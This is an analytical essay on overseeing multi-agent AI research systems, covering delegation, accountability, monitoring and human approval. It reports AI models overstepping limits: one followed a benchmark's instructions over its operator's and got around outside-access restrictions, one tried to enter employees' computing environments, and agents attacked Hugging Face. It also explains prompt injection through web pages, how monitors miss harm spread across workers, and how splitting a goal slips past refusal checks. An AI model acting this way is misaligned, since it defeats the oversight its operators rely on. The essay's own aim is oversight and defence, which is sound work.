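Narrow permissions don't prevent every misuse. A read-only token stops a worker from altering patient records, but the worker can still copy a patient's details into its report, and the orchestrator may then send that report to an outside model.

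### Instructions inside the material

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. A web page can contain an instruction addressed to AI systems, and a worker that reads the page may follow it. If the worker's summary repeats the instruction, the orchestrator may treat it as a finding and pass it to workers with more access. Tomašev and colleagues list such traps among the threats, along with prompts that spread between agents by making each one reproduce them.

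Text that a model reads can lead it to disregard its instructions even when the text isn't malicious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the company told a model to post its results only in Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead and got around restrictions on outside access to do so.

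Tomašev and colleagues recommend filtering the text that agents receive and giving each agent the fewest permissions it needs. Limiting permissions is more dependable because a filter has to recognise every harmful instruction, while a worker without access to the ordering system can't place an order whatever it reads. But the orchestrator may place the order after reading the worker's summary, so its tool calls need limits too.

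### Agreeing on a check before the work starts

Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", an orchestrator delegates a subtask only if the result can be verified precisely. Otherwise, it splits the subtask further until each part can be verified this way. The worker agrees to the check in advance and must decline the job if it can't supply the required evidence. This suits code that has to pass tests, or a proof that a proof checker can confirm.

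Splitting research among workers can leave the most important claim unchecked. For example, if the hypothesis is that extra phosphate groups on a nucleoporin cause ALS, one worker can confirm that the cited papers exist, another that the code runs, and a third that the figures match the data. But none of the three judges whether all this supports the proposed cause. Similarly, Kosmos's interpretations were much less reliable than its data analyses. Tomašev and colleagues accept that open-ended research is hard to verify and needs either highly trusted workers or expensive oversight.

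### Who answers for a fault

Suppose a report recommends a dose ten times too high. A worker model misread a unit, the orchestrator had not asked for units in its instruction, a reviewing model missed the error, and the scientist approved the report. The developer had chosen all the models. For each party, there is a reasonable case that another was at fault.

Tomašev and colleagues propose passing responsibility up the chain of delegation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it. B sends A its own result and a signed statement about C's work. A then checks what B did and whether B properly checked C. The signature shows who vouched for the result, which is useful in a dispute, but the statement can still be wrong. If B and C run on the same model, B may miss C's error for the same reason C made it.

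For long chains they add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. A model can't pay compensation, so the first option makes sense only if a company or laboratory accepts that liability. An ownership credential like the one above would at least identify the agent's owner.

They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control is put into the chain to absorb the blame. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) makes users responsible for any decisions they make using the system's outputs. That is fair for the decision to run an experiment, which the scientist controls, but it would be much less fair for a fault in a worker model's search that the scientist had no practical way of seeing.

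Finding the cause of a fault can also require more than a log. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants outside investigators to examine cases where agents misbehave. They would establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A provenance record could help answer the first two questions, but answering the last would require the developer's training data and methods. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

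### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no experiments, although *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) calls it an empirical study. Experiments on other systems provide some indirect evidence for two of the three main remedies that *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes.

| Remedy | Related evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded authority | Cloud computing has had tokens with added restrictions since at least 2014, but the proposal doesn't test them on AI agents | Whether an orchestrator can judge how little access a worker needs |
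| Agreed checks | An added verification step raised task success in one test by Cemri and colleagues | Whether this helps when the result is an interpretation |
| Traceable responsibility | An auditing model found altered claims far more reliably with the full record than without it, in a test by Queen and colleagues | Who should bear the cost once the record shows what happened |

Bounded authority has the least evidence here, but it probably also needs the least, because ordinary software can enforce the limit without relying on a model's judgement. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, similarly consider loosely worded instructions inadequate as a safety layer for agents that can start physical experiments.

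### More messages than anyone can read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an incident in which agents attacked Hugging Face. One person skimming each for 30 seconds would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Checking calculations or running attached code would take longer.

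Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Even if all three had read at that speed for eight hours on each of those days, they would have covered only about a quarter of the material.

An ordinary research question produces far less to read. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, ten workers might make 15 tool calls each. Adding one instruction and one report per worker brings the total to 170 items. Reading them at the same speed would take nearly an hour and a half, which a scientist might do for an important result but not for every question.

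Reading a random sample helps only with common problems. Someone who spends a little over eight hours reading 1,000 of 70,000 messages has a 63% chance of seeing at least one suspicious message if there are 70, but only a 13% chance if there are ten. Two messages that look suspicious only when read together are even harder to catch.

Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem of overseeing many agents to a manager's span of control, the number of people one manager can effectively supervise. They leave open how many agents an expert can oversee with an acceptable error rate, since it depends on the task and the agents' reliability. A model can read all the messages and pick out a few for the expert, but the expert then depends on that model's judgement too.

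### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI's July account describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company said that the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not covered, and that it paused internal access to the model. The safety controls had mostly checked one action at a time, but in some cases a series of steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

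OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the actions and decides whether to continue. The company had also found that the model's recall of instructions got worse over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

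To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, which another organisation might rate as more serious, the model tried to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason.

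The account doesn't include the number of cases, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, so some of the apparent improvement may be chance. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but OpenAI is reporting on a model and a monitor that it built itself.

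An orchestrator with many workers makes this kind of monitoring harder. One worker may collect information, a second may combine it with something else, and a third may act on the result. A monitor that follows each worker separately would see three records that each look harmless. To notice a problem, it would have to join the records in the right order and include any messages the workers send each other directly.

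### Dangerous goals and harmless subtasks

In their 2025 preprint, Co-Scientist's developers reported a preliminary test in which the system refused all 1,200 adversarial research goals. The true failure rate for goals of the same kind is therefore probably below about 0.25%, or one in 400. That is a good result for a first test, but a failure rate of one in 400 could still matter in a widely used system.

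The result doesn't show how the system would handle other kinds of attempt, such as starting with an acceptable goal and changing it gradually through feedback, or spreading a project over several sessions. It also doesn't show how much legitimate research the system would block, because a system that refused every goal would score 1,200 out of 1,200 too. Work on vaccines and antibiotic resistance, for example, can resemble dangerous work.

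*Risks of AI scientists* calls for tests designed for this setting, which it says do not exist. These would use realistic scientific workflows, starting with simple departures from a protocol and progressing to violations that take many steps. They would also examine how a safeguard in one field affects work in another.

Google DeepMind has since put Co-Scientist through extensive internal and external safety evaluations, according to its May 2026 announcement, including independent ones for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The developers used the findings to build classifiers, programs that flag unethical research goals and help keep unsafe information out of the output. This suggests that the evaluations revealed room for improvement. But the announcement gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous goals the classifiers catch or how many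 legitimate ones they wrongly flag.

Dividing a task can defeat such checks. Suppose someone wants to follow a stranger home. One worker identifies the street in a photograph, another looks up train times, and a third finds out when a nearby gym closes. Each request is ordinary, and a worker that sees only its own part has no reason to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues note that the harmful purpose often becomes visible only when someone combines the results, and that a sophisticated user can exploit this by deliberately splitting up an illicit goal.

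When one orchestrator splits a project into tasks, it has the whole goal in its context, so developers should check the goal there and again when the results are combined. Telling each worker model the purpose would allow it to refuse as well. These measures don't help if the user divides the project first and sends the parts to different systems. Linking requests across companies might reveal the whole project, but it would also expose a great deal of confidential research.

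Jimenez and colleagues therefore want controls on dangerous capabilities as well as on stated goals. Agents with access to biological design, chemistry or automated experiments would be evaluated before release, work under restricted access and keep audit logs, as in existing biosafety systems. A supplier or laboratory could then stop a dangerous step even if every earlier request had looked harmless.

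### Should people approve the work?

*Nature* accompanied the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026 with an editorial titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, which argues that scientists must set the goals and judge the results. Nature Asia reports that both teams also say a scientist would always be in the loop. The biotechnology magazine GEN takes a similar position and adds that people must also set constraints and risks. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits its claim to the present, arguing that AI must not yet replace human judgement in peer review, ethical evaluation and the validation of results.

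This position is reasonable because choosing a research goal involves deciding which problems matter, and no verifier can settle that. Current systems are also weak at judging results, as Kosmos's interpretations and the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed.

Jimenez and colleagues, some of whom built the multi-agent research system Denario, expect AI systems to take over much of the incremental work of science and argue that institutions should change to accommodate this. Human referees can't keep up with plausible machine-written papers, so journals could require runnable code with a machine-readable provenance record, and use software to check citations and statistics. Referees would then have more time for conceptual questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise identifies validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck.

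The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Jimenez and colleagues still want people to frame the important questions and take responsibility for the direction of research. They also propose that a person explicitly authorise any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention and any release of an agent that can modify itself, with each decision logged. They differ from the first position mainly in how much routine checking they would leave to software.

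Both positions face the objection that approval can become a formality. Suppose a system sends a scientist 200 requests a day, and one of them is dangerous. Reading each request for two minutes would take almost seven hours. A scientist who approves everything without reading will be right 99.5% of the time and will see no sign of the problem until the dangerous request does damage. Tomašev and colleagues expect people who receive too many requests to start approving them by habit. Jimenez and colleagues add that fluent, convincing answers can weaken critical thinking.

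If software does all the routine analysis, scientists also get less practice at recognising bad analyses but remain responsible for approving them. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, a 2026 opinion article, therefore examines how people can stay meaningfully engaged with opaque systems when being present isn't enough.

One way to ask people for fewer approvals, proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, is to let routine, reversible steps run without interruption and demand more of the person when a step is uncertain or has serious consequences. A system could search the literature freely but would need permission to order a chemical. This leaves people more attention for the decisions that need it, provided the system classifies the steps correctly. For irreversible actions, fixed rules are safer than letting the orchestrator decide when to ask.

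Tomašev and colleagues also suggest making approvers write down their reasons or describe how the plan might fail. To maintain people's skills, they suggest occasionally giving them tasks an AI system could do. Both measures take time, and an approver could have a language model write the reasons. A laboratory could test whether its approvals work by planting a few faulty requests and counting how many the approver stops.

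Approval also means more when the person has real alternatives. The oncologists who picked leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's list shaped the research. A scientist who receives one finished plan and a button to approve it has much less to decide. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what an effective authorisation screen would look like in a working laboratory.
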